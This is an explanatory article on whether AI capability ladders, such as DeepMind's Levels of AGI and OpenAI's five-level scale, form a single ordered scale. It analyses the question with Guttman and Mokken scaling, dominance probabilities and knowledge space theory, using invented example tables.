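# Do AI capability levels form a single ordered scale?

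## Capability ladders and the uneven systems they are applied to

A capability ladder is a numbered series of levels meant to rank artificial intelligence (AI) systems from least to most capable. Each level has a requirement, for instance that a system can hold a conversation, or that it does a task better than 90% of skilled adults. Assigning a level summarizes what a system can and cannot do in one number, which suits people who have no time to read test results. It also assumes that capabilities come in an order, but AI systems often do well at things people find hard while failing at things people find easy.

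Several ladders appeared from 2023 onward, partly because researchers had never agreed on a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do the range of mental work people do. A ladder lets them discuss how far systems have come without first settling what counts as AGI. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the work on Google DeepMind's ladder, makes roughly this case in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, saying that AGI is a controversial concept and that people like having "a very practical, empirical definition".

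### Who uses ladders

Regulators used numbered levels before AI laboratories did. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system does all the driving, wherever a typical human driver could). The US Department of Transportation's 2016 guidance on automated vehicles made manufacturers responsible for assigning an SAE level to their own systems. The department's road safety agency would review those assignments and tell a manufacturer if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

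For AI more broadly, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, has built nine ladders, each with five levels, for abilities such as language, vision, social interaction and creativity. It hopes they will help governments judge which levels of performance should raise ethical or safety concerns, and which occupations AI could affect. Its published ratings date from November 2024, so they are a poor guide to current systems.

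Laboratories use levels to describe their progress and to decide on precautions. OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets graded thresholds for dangerous abilities. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that in September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that threshold can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, introduced numbered AI Safety Levels in 2023.

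Forecasters predict when AI will reach particular levels. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this for a series of milestones, including Automated Coder (the full automation of coding) and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks).

### DeepMind's ladder

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out a ladder called "Levels of AGI" and cited the driving levels as a precedent. They grade systems on performance (depth), which is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. This gives a grid with six rows for performance and two columns for generality. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

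| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | human-in-the-loop computing, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none yet |
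| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The placements are approximate and reflect the systems of 2023. Level 4 originally had the name "Virtuoso", which older summaries still use.

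From Level 2 upward, Morris and colleagues set percentiles by comparing a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge its English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 compares the system with unskilled humans. Level 0 is defined by type of technology, not performance. Calculators are at Level 0 because they are not AI, although any calculator beats every human at arithmetic.

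A general system's level depends on how well it does on "most" cognitive tasks, but the ladder does not specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. They expected systems to remain uneven on the way to AGI and suggested that developers publish each model's mix of levels in its documentation.

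The mix of strengths and weaknesses has changed a great deal since then. Mathematics was one of the weaker areas in 2023, but three years later GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers, Fried reported.

The grid has much finer steps for depth than for breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the criteria people use to classify AI agents, relays the criticism that Morris and colleagues treat generality as a choice between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose five levels of generality, based on the range of tasks an agent masters.

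Morris and colleagues also measure autonomy on a separate scale from capability. Its six levels run from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher autonomy levels possible, but designers and users still choose the level and may have good reasons to choose a low one.

### OpenAI's ladder

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a different kind of ladder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* described its five levels, which executives and other senior leaders had drawn up and the company considered a work in progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gave the short definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced, but its account differs slightly from Bloomberg's.

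| Level | Definition in the OpenAI document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | the kind of AI available in mid-2024 |
| 2: Reasoners | human-level problem-solving | solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | systems that can take actions | can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | can come up with new innovations |
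| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | the same |

The differences in wording matter at Levels 3 and 4. A program that books a restaurant table takes actions, so it meets the short definition of an agent, but it is far from being able to work unsupervised for several days. Aiding in invention is also a much less demanding standard than inventing. The choice of wording alone could therefore determine whether a system counts as having reached Level 4 without Level 3.

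OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to reaching Level 2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later associated Level 2 with the company's o1 models and expected that level to lead to agents, according to Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*. The list does not mention AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, could not tell whether AGI would arrive at Level 4, at Level 5 or at some unlisted Level 6. This was still unclear in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at Astra's launch but called this his personal belief and left users to decide whether the model qualified as AGI.

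DeepMind's ladder grades one quality by degree. On any single task, a system at the 99th percentile is also above the 50th, so a system that meets the requirement for Level 4 also meets the one for Level 2. This guarantee applies only to one task at a time, however, and a general system faces thousands. OpenAI's ladder lists different kinds of ability. Being an innovator does not by definition require being an agent, and critics have questioned the order of the levels for that reason. If every innovator turns out to be an agent, that will be a discovery about how AI systems work.

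### Profiles and skipped levels

A single level summarises a system's capability profile, the list of its scores or passes on separate abilities, and leaves out some of that detail. A profile is uneven, or "jagged", when the system is strong on some abilities and weak on others that people would expect to be easier. A system skips a level when it fails that level's requirement but meets the requirement of a higher one.

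Suppose an office adopts a ladder for AI assistants. Level 1 is summarising a long report accurately. Level 2 is keeping a manager's calendar for a week without a clash. Level 3 is drafting a contract that a lawyer would approve.

| | Level 1: report | Level 2: calendar | Level 3: contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | pass | pass | fail |
| Assistant B | pass | fail | pass |

Assistant A fits the ladder and sits at Level 2. Assistant B passes Levels 1 and 3 but fails Level 2. B could be placed at Level 1, because it fails the next level up, or at Level 3, because that is the hardest level it passes. The office's ladder has no rule for choosing between them. Someone told only that B is at Level 3 may well assign it the calendar, which it can't manage.

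Real AI systems have uneven profiles. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems in ten areas drawn from a psychological theory of human abilities, each worth ten percentage points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total, with zeros in four areas. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in two areas and a zero in one. Stronger models have since replaced both, but these scores show that a system can earn a respectable total while failing completely in one area.

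Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Morris co-wrote, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. The researchers propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting a "cognitive profile" that shows what share of the people the system beats in each faculty. They think a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty would probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

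"Jagged" has become the standard word for this unevenness. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and uses "jagged competence" more narrowly for strong performance on a task combined with failures on particular inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "jagged" for capabilities that vary widely across tasks and contexts, and concludes that this variation makes it difficult to assess general-purpose AI with a single metric. For example, performance tends to drop when users write in languages other than English.

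### Four things the order can mean

People who rank one capability level above another can mean at least four things: that the higher level is harder, that it requires the lower one, that it arrives later, or that it matters more for risk.

Capability levels are perhaps most naturally read as ranking difficulty, but that could mean difficulty for AI or for people. The OECD orders its levels by how hard the tasks are for AI, while DeepMind's percentiles compare systems with people. The two can differ sharply because what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa, an observation known since 1988 as Moravec's paradox. For example, many computer systems perform complex mathematics, while most robots struggle to fold laundry.

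A stronger reading is that each level requires the ones below it, as long division requires subtraction. This is the only one of the four readings that rules out skipped levels, because a level can be harder than the one below it, and can usually arrive later, even if some systems reach it without passing through the lower one. Altman's remark about a springboard suggests this stronger reading. On the OECD's scales, a rating means that AI can robustly do everything up to that level, but it describes the state of the art as a whole. Any specific system may lack some aspects of the ability, so one system might supply the lower levels and another the higher ones.

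The driving levels don't describe a sequence in time, though many people assume they do. SAE International calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers work as names, and denies that they imply any ranking by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. It gives the example of driverless people movers at airports, which count as Level 4 and have run for decades on fixed, enclosed tracks. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is a much harder engineering problem despite its lower number. In this case, the order of the levels matches neither difficulty nor date of deployment. Goldman raised the possibility that OpenAI might similarly skip a level or two on its own ladder.

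Risk tracks capability levels even less closely. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme dangers mainly at their top two levels, but they do not think risk simply rises with level. An Expert AGI would probably displace more workers than a Competent one but make fewer mistakes in the tasks people give it. They also point out that the order in which a system gains skills can matter for safety, for example if it acquires strong chemical engineering knowledge before strong ethical reasoning. A single overall level would not reveal that combination. OpenAI's "critical" designation for Astra avoids this problem because it applies only to cybersecurity.

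Anyone who relies on a ladder therefore has to decide which of these meanings they need, and then whether the evidence supports it. The most basic question is whether a set of levels forms a single order at all, and how closely the measured abilities of real systems follow it. Forecasters also need to know whether they can use a system's current level to predict reliably which ability comes next, and when. The stakes are highest for safety thresholds, where the question is whether failure at a lower level is good evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability placed higher up.

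## What makes a set of levels a single order

The AI systems rated on a capability scale may not form a single order, even though the level numbers always do, whatever requirements are attached to them. Whether the systems do depends on their capability profiles, and mathematicians have exact terms for the ways in which profiles can be ordered or fail to be.

### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

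A partial order compares things by a relation, written x ≤ y, that obeys three rules. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (2024), which evaluates language models on several criteria at once, gives them in their standard form:

- x ≤ x for everything in the set (reflexivity);
- if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z (transitivity);
- if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x and y are the same (antisymmetry).

A partial order may leave some pairs unranked. In ancestry, for example, a grandmother is an ancestor of two cousins, but neither cousin is an ancestor of the other. A total order obeys the same three rules and also ranks every pair, as the whole numbers do. The levels of a ladder need a total order. Several systems can share a level, but any two systems should be comparable.

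Rankings can easily fail to be transitive. Suppose three systems take three tests, and an evaluator ranks one system above another if it does better on at least two tests. System A can then rank above B, B above C, and C above A.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System K | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| System L | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| System M | 1 | 3 | 2 |

K beats L, L beats M, and M beats K. No ladder can hold all three.

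Dominance avoids such cycles by being a much stricter rule. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) applies this rule to optimisers, algorithms that search for the best value of a function, and treats two of them as incomparable when each is better than the other on some criterion. AI systems can be incomparable in the same way. If one system scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in planning, and another scores 60 and 70, neither dominates. A third system with 85 and 75 dominates both.

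If each of two systems beats the other on at least one ability, dominance cannot rank them, and testing more abilities will not change that. A further test can also undo the ranking of a pair that dominance does order, so more detailed profiles tend to leave fewer pairs ranked. Small measurement errors have the same effect, since a slight deficit on one test out of twenty is enough to break dominance.

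### How often dominance ranks two systems

The chance of a clear ranking between two systems falls quickly as the number of abilities grows. Suppose that d abilities are independent, meaning that a system's score on one gives no information about its score on any other, and that ties never happen. Each of two randomly chosen systems then has an even chance of being ahead on any one ability, and a (1/2)^d chance of being ahead on all d. The probability that one of them dominates the other is therefore 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d). That is 1 in 2 for two abilities, 1 in 8 for four, and 1 in 512 for ten, the number of faculties in Google DeepMind's 2026 follow-up to its ladder.

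Larger groups are even harder to rank in a single order. Bollobás and Winkler (1988), in *The longest chain among random points in euclidean space*, studied the largest set of random points in which one point of every pair dominates the other. Pittel (2026) showed that, for n points and d independent dimensions, this set almost never has more than about 2.72 × n^(1/d) members. Given 10,000 random systems with four independent abilities, an evaluator could almost never rank more than about 27 of them in a single order.

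With enough independent abilities, there is probably no pair of systems in which one beats the other on every ability. *Random high-dimensional orders* (2016) puts the threshold for this at about 2 × log₂ n abilities for n systems, or roughly 13 abilities for 100 systems. With 20 abilities, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the 4,950 pairs among those 100 systems can be ranked.

Real abilities are not independent, and positive correlation between them makes it more common for one system to dominate another by being ahead on every ability. In a simple model, one system's lead over another on each ability is the sum of a part shared by all abilities and a separate part for that ability alone. If all these parts are drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5. The system is ahead on all d abilities only if its shared lead exceeds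 every separate deficit. The shared lead must therefore be the largest of d + 1 numbers that are equally likely to be the largest, which has probability 1/(d + 1). Either system could be the one ahead, so the probability of dominance is 2/(d + 1).

| Abilities | Chance of a ranking, independent | Chance of a ranking, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 2/5 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 2/11 |

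Two AI systems can be ranked across ten abilities only if one is at least as good as the other at all ten. This is about 90 times as likely when the abilities are moderately correlated as when they are uncorrelated, but more than four in five pairs of systems still can't be ranked. Only perfect correlation guarantees a ranking for every pair.

AI systems probably come much closer to a single order than they would if their capabilities were independent. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes a model's scores across benchmarks as low-dimensional, meaning that a few underlying numbers account for much of the variation. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for each of several systems and found that the profiles had broadly the same shape but differed in overall level. When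 profiles have the same shape, one system can be higher than another on every capability, so uneven systems can still form a single order if they are all uneven in the same way.

### The cumulative scale

Capability ladders usually record passes and fails rather than scores. The social scientist Louis Guttman worked out what an order requires in that case, doing much of the work for the US War Department's surveys of soldiers' attitudes during the Second World War. In Stouffer, Guttman and colleagues (1950), *Measurement and Prediction*, a set of questions forms a scale if nobody does worse on any question than someone who ranks lower. In other words, dominance must rank every pair of people with different answers. For questions with only two answers, this is the same as requiring that anyone who passes a harder question also passes every easier one. Such a scale is called a cumulative scale,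 or Guttman scale.

Stouffer and colleagues illustrate a perfect scale with three statistics problems of rising difficulty. Three right-or-wrong answers allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, but only four would occur on a perfect scale: none right, the first right, the first two right, and all three right. A teacher who sees a score of 2 would then know that the student solved the first two problems, whereas on an ordinary test the student could have solved any two.

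Five pass-or-fail levels have 2^5 = 32 possible patterns, and only six fit a ladder. With 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail and Level 1 on the left, those six are 00000, 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110 and 11111. Each of the other 26 patterns skips a level, with a fail somewhere to the left of a pass. For k levels, k + 1 of the 2^k possible patterns fit. With ten levels, only 11 of 1,024 patterns fit, so each added level makes a single order a stronger claim.

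A ladder can fail because its levels are in the wrong order, which renumbering can fix, or because no order fits every system. In the office example, Level 1 was summarising a report, Level 2 keeping a calendar and Level 3 drafting a contract. Assistant B passed Levels 1 and 3 but not Level 2. If every assistant that passed only two levels were like B, the office could fix the ladder by swapping the numbers of Levels 2 and 3. However, Assistant A passed only Levels 1 and 2, so under any numbering either A or B skips a level.

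Guttman defined a scale for a given population, and an order can hold in one population and fail in another. Psychologists have found this with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people want, know and believe. They test children on five tasks of increasing difficulty, from recognising that people want different things to recognising that someone may hide an emotion. According to *Same or different*, the scale has good psychometric properties, but autistic children show a different pattern of answers from other groups. An order that holds for one generation of AI models could also fail when developers change how they build the models.

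### Measuring the fit

No real set of results is likely to fit perfectly, so Guttman needed a measure of how close it comes. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of individual results that one can correctly recover from each test-taker's rank:

reproducibility = 1 − (number of errors ÷ total number of results)

The usual cut-off for an acceptable scale is 0.90. Stouffer and colleagues admit that they set this figure arbitrarily.

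Here are eight invented systems on a five-level ladder.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| U | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| V | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
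| **Passes** | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | |

The table has 8 × 5 = 40 results. U, V and W would each fit the ladder if one of its own results were changed, so there are three errors. Reproducibility is therefore 1 − 3/40 = 0.925, which makes the ladder acceptable by the usual standard.

Errors can also be counted against the pattern predicted by the number of levels passed. W passed four levels, so the predicted pattern is passes at Levels 1 to 4 and a fail at Level 5, which is wrong at Levels 4 and 5. U and V also produce two errors each. With six errors in total, reproducibility is 0.85 and the same ladder fails. Linacre (2000) points out this ambiguity in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*. Guttman arranged rows and columns to minimize errors, whereas some widely used statistical software grouped people by their total score.

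A more serious problem is that lopsided pass rates raise the coefficient. If 90% of systems fail a level, predicting a fail every time gets 90% of that level's results right, whether or not the level belongs on the scale. In the table above, predicting the more common result at each level would be right 30 times out of 40, so reproducibility as Guttman counted it could not have been below 0.75.

AI ladders are especially prone to this, because often every current system passes the bottom levels and none passes the top ones. Suppose all systems pass Level 1, none passes Level 4 or 5, and half pass each of Levels 2 and 3, with no connection between the two. A quarter of the systems will then pass Level 3 and fail Level 2. Each of those systems has one error in its five results, so 5% of all results are errors and reproducibility is 0.95. By that measure the levels form a nearly perfect scale,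 even though the only two levels that tell systems apart are unrelated.

Stouffer and colleagues knew of the problem and advised testing at least ten pass-or-fail questions, several of them with pass rates between 30% and 70%. They thought four or five questions with more extreme pass rates would give little assurance. They also advised checking the pattern of errors. Scattered errors suggest many small influences, but if the same misfit keeps recurring, a second variable is probably involved. U, V and W each skip a different level. If all three had skipped Level 2, the more likely explanation would be that Level 2 measures something else.

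Reproducibility needs to be corrected for chance, and later researchers tried to do this. If five levels were unrelated and each result were a coin toss, reproducibility would still average about 0.78 by Guttman's way of counting. Kenny (1977), in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*, proposed two estimates of the chance value, one of which treats the items as independent. Psychologists often add an index of consistency, which compares the coefficient of reproducibility with the value expected by chance and should be at least 0.50. *The longitudinal relations between mental state talk and theory of mind* describes reproducibility as the more lenient of the two measures.

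Another correction, from the sociologist Herbert Menzel, divides the errors by the largest number possible given the pass rates. For the invented systems, that maximum is 10, so three errors give 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. This passes Menzel's suggested cut-off of between 0.60 and 0.65, but six errors give 0.40, which is below it. Linacre simulated these coefficients and found that they also depend on how widely the test-takers and the questions are spread. He concluded that they are of little use for judging data quality.

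Pass rates on their own are even weaker evidence. In the table, they fall steadily from 8 to 2, yet three of the eight systems skip a level. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* makes the same distinction between an order found in a group and one found in individuals. To see whether individuals follow an order, researchers have to look at each individual's whole profile. *Do Theory of Mind and Mental Time Travel abilities build on joint cognitive foundations?* did this for 120 children, who each took three theory-of-mind tasks. One hundred of them, or 83%, had one of the four patterns that fit a cumulative scale. This is good evidence of an order, but about one child in six did not follow it, even though all three tasks tested versions of a single ability. The levels of an AI ladder can be much less alike than these tasks were.

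### Mokken's probabilistic scale

Guttman's model doesn't allow for chance. A strong student who makes a careless slip on an easy question counts against the scale as much as one who never learned the topic. In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken published a version in which a more able test-taker is more likely to pass, but not certain to. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003) describes two forms of this model, one stricter than the other.

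The weaker model, monotone homogeneity, makes three assumptions:

- a single underlying ability is behind all the results;
- the chance of passing any item never falls as that ability rises;
- among test-takers of equal ability, passing one item makes passing another neither more nor less likely.

In Mokken scaling, the weaker model, monotone homogeneity, is enough to rank test-takers by how many items they pass, but it does not put the items in order. Level 2 might be easier than Level 3 for weak systems and harder for strong ones. The stronger model, double monotonicity, rules this out by requiring items to have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. A scale of AI capability levels needs the stronger model because its numbers are meant to order the levels for every system.

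Mokken measured fit with a coefficient called H, which the psychologist Jane Loevinger had developed earlier. It compares the errors in the data with the number that would occur if the items were unrelated:

H = 1 − (errors observed ÷ errors expected by chance)

Van Schuur gives an example with 100 people, of whom 60 pass an easy item and 20 pass a hard one. If the items were unrelated, 20 × 40/100 = 8 people would pass the hard item and fail the easy one. In the example, only two do, so H = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect cumulative scale has an H of 1, and unrelated items have an H of about 0. As a rule of thumb, Mokken required every pair of items to have a positive H and every item to have an H above 0.30 when compared with all the others.

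The lopsided ladder that scored so high on reproducibility has an H of 0, because its levels 2 and 3 produce exactly as many errors as expected by chance.

The eight invented systems fit a single order better. The table has three cases in which a system passes one level and fails a lower one, compared with about 5.6 expected by chance, so H is 0.47. Among the levels that some systems pass and others fail, every pair has a positive H and every level has an H above 0.30, which satisfies Mokken's rule. But eight systems are too few to rule out chance, and van Schuur warns against accepting a value of H without a significance test.

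All three errors in the table are between neighbouring levels. H is only 0.11 for Levels 3 and 4, but no system passes Level 5 without Level 3. A ladder can thus order distant levels reliably while providing very little evidence about the order of neighbouring ones. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills* faced a similar problem and merged tasks with similar pass rates into single stages. A ladder's designers could do the same, though the ladder would then have fewer levels.

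The same kind of counting works for a single test-taker. The pattern 10101 contains three pairs in which the test-taker fails a lower item and passes a higher one, and 00111 contains six. This would let evaluators find which AI systems depart furthest from a single order, even if most others fit it well.

Roskam, Van den Wollenberg and Jansen (1986), in *The Mokken scale*, call Mokken's approach "an unfruitful compromise" between a Guttman scale and classical test theory, and argue that H is an ambiguous basis for defining a scale. They prefer the Rasch model, which specifies the exact curve linking ability to the chance of success. Its assumptions are strict, however, and van Schuur recommends it mainly for tests with more than about 20 items, which is many more than the number of levels on any of the ladders described earlier. Factor analysis is not a safe substitute either. When van Schuur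 ran a closely related method on invented data that formed a perfect cumulative scale, the results suggested two dimensions instead of one.

### Inclusive and free-standing levels

Designers can guarantee that a set of levels is consistent by making each level inclusive, so that reaching Level 3 means meeting the requirements of Levels 1, 2 and 3. Every system then has exactly one level, which is the number of consecutive requirements it meets starting from Level 1, and no test result can contradict the order.

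A system that skips a level is placed below the highest level whose requirement it meets. In the invented table, W meets the requirement for Level 5 but stays at Level 3, and U stays at Level 1. As a result, the lowest levels contain many very different systems.

| Inclusive level | Profiles it covers, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 |

Half of all possible profiles end up at Level 0, from a system that fails everything to one that fails Level 1 but passes the other four. An inclusive level is therefore only a lower bound on what a system can do, and reading "Level 0" as "harmless" or "useless" may be a serious mistake.

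Designers can also write free-standing levels, each described without reference to the others, as in OpenAI's short definitions. These levels form a single order only if systems that meet a higher level also meet the lower ones. That may happen because the higher ability depends on the lower one, or because developers happen to build systems that acquire the abilities in that sequence. Either way, the order is a prediction about systems. A single reliable exception refutes it as a universal rule, but it can still hold as a tendency, which H measures.

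On any one task, a system that reaches one of DeepMind's levels necessarily meets every lower level too. The same would hold for general systems, and none could skip a level, if Morris and colleagues fixed what share of tasks counts as "most" and used that share at every level. For example, a system that reaches the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks is also above the 50th on those tasks.

Even so, ordering the levels would not put the systems themselves in a single order, because a higher-level system could still be worse at some tasks. Suppose "most" means 60% of tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and at the bottom on the rest would be Level 4. A system at the 85th percentile on every task would be Level 2, but it would beat the Level 4 system on 40% of tasks, and an employer who needed those tasks done would be better off with it.

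### Prerequisites that branch

Abilities that don't form a single line can still be partly ordered, because some depend on others. Doignon and Falmagne (1985) founded knowledge space theory, which represents these dependencies, as a way of assessing students. They describe a person by a knowledge state, the set of problems that person can solve, and then ask which sets can occur. A student's state gives much more information than a mark. Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, criticize standard tests like the SAT, used for US college admissions, for sorting everyone into a few dozen ordered categories.

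Suppose that, in the office ladder example, an assistant must be able to summarise a report before it can keep a calendar or draft a contract, but neither of those two skills depends on the other. Five of the eight possible states can then occur: no skills; the report alone; the report and the calendar; the report and the contract; and all three. A ladder would allow only four. Assistant B, which skipped a level on the ladder, is in one of these five states. The structure still excludes an assistant that can draft contracts but cannot summarise a report, so it keeps the ladder's correct claim that summarising comes first. It does not rank A against B.

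A state respects a partial order of prerequisites if, whenever it contains an ability, it also contains everything that ability requires. By a theorem Garrett Birkhoff published in 1937, each partial order gives a different list of such states, and one can recover the order from the list. One ability is a prerequisite of another if every state containing the second also contains the first. When the partial order is a single line of k abilities, the list has k + 1 states, and the result is a Guttman scale. When there are no prerequisites, all 2^k states are possible.

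A skill can also have alternative prerequisites, which no partial order can express. Doignon and Falmagne give an example using ten types of problem from beginning algebra. To graph a line from its equation, a student needs four basic skills, such as plotting a point, and must also be able either to graph integer functions or to both multiply binomials and simplify quotients with exponents. The theory allows for such cases by dropping one of the conditions behind Birkhoff's theorem, that the problems common to any two states also form a state. It keeps the condition, stated in *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* (Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues, 1990), that combining any two states gives another state.

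The ten algebra problems have 1,024 conceivable states, each a different set of problems that a student can solve. A single order would allow 11 of these states. The structure in the example allows 34, which rules out nearly 97% of the possibilities but still lets students learn the problems in more than one order. In another example, with four problems, six of the 24 conceivable learning orders are valid.

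A branching structure can also show what a student may learn next. In the algebra example, a student who has mastered five particular problems is ready for three others, and a teacher may start with any of them. Millions of students have used ALEKS, a teaching system based on the theory, which makes this kind of prediction. Its beginning algebra course has as many as 650 types of problem and millions of possible states, but 25 to 35 questions are enough to assess a student. When students then try a problem that ALEKS predicts they are ready for, they succeed about 93% of the time.

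This evidence comes from people learning school subjects, and two assumptions behind it may not hold for AI. One is that a learner can get from any state to a larger one by mastering problems one at a time, whereas a single training run can give a model many abilities at once. The other is that knowing more never prevents someone from learning something new. Doignon and Falmagne also describe working out the prerequisites as enormously demanding, even for school subjects, where they could draw on huge collections of students' results.

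## How a system can reach a higher level without a lower one

Soon after OpenAI's ladder became public in July 2024, a critic objected that its five entries (chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations) are different applications of AI, or different outcomes of building it, rather than levels. Numbering them implies that OpenAI knew what each one requires and in what order they would come, and the critic doubted that it knew either.

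The objection starts from people. Many dependable workers could not solve problems at the level of a doctorate, so acting on someone's behalf (Level 3) does not seem to require Level 2. Many grocery stores, taxi companies and factories have no one with a doctorate on the staff, so Level 5 does not seem to require Level 2 either. The critic described three systems that would break the order, and thought GPT-5, then unreleased, might turn out to be any of them:

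- an organization that cannot innovate (Level 5 without Level 4);
- an agent without doctorate-level reasoning (Level 3 without Level 2);
- an innovator that cannot work independently for several days (Level 4 without Level 3).

In practice, AI systems could still reach the levels in order, even though the definitions don't require it. A taxi company can operate without employees who have doctorates because its staff have a lot of ordinary competence. An AI system that lacks this competence might need exceptional reasoning to compensate.

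Two replies argued that some levels are so closely linked that they would arrive nearly together. One linked Level 3 with Level 5 and, less closely, Level 2 with Level 4. Its argument was that AI already works faster and recalls more facts than any person, so a model that learned to carry out long tasks would immediately be superhuman at them. The other suggested that reasoning about unfamiliar problems takes agency, and that an agent able to run itself could also coordinate copies of itself, so Level 5 would arrive with Level 3.

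The link between Levels 2 and 4 has held up fairly well. Altman associated Level 2 with the o1 models of 2024, and within about two years OpenAI's models were helping to solve open problems in mathematics. The idea that hard reasoning needs agency has held up less well, at least if agency means the independent work of Level 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Yet the model completed only about 21% of a set of real freelance projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The link between Levels 3 and 5 is harder to test, because no system clearly meets all the requirements of either level.

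Even if innovation requires reasoning and an organization requires agency, these pairs form two branches rather than a ladder, as long as neither pair depends on the other. If conversation comes before both, ten of the 32 possible combinations of levels can occur, compared with six on a ladder. The ten include all three of the critic's systems.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines

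People tend to rank tasks by how much time or training a person would need, but that ranking often doesn't match how hard the tasks are for machines. Some of the best evidence comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 projects, most of them past jobs that freelancers supplied. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median one took a person 11.5 hours. Three people decide by majority whether each AI submission is at least as good as the professional's work and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

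The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the human hours a job required increased. If difficulty for AI rose with human effort, the rate would have fallen. Agents could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. On a scale that ranked these jobs by human hours, agents would reach many higher levels without reaching lower ones. The human order can still hold within one field, such as coding, where tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI.

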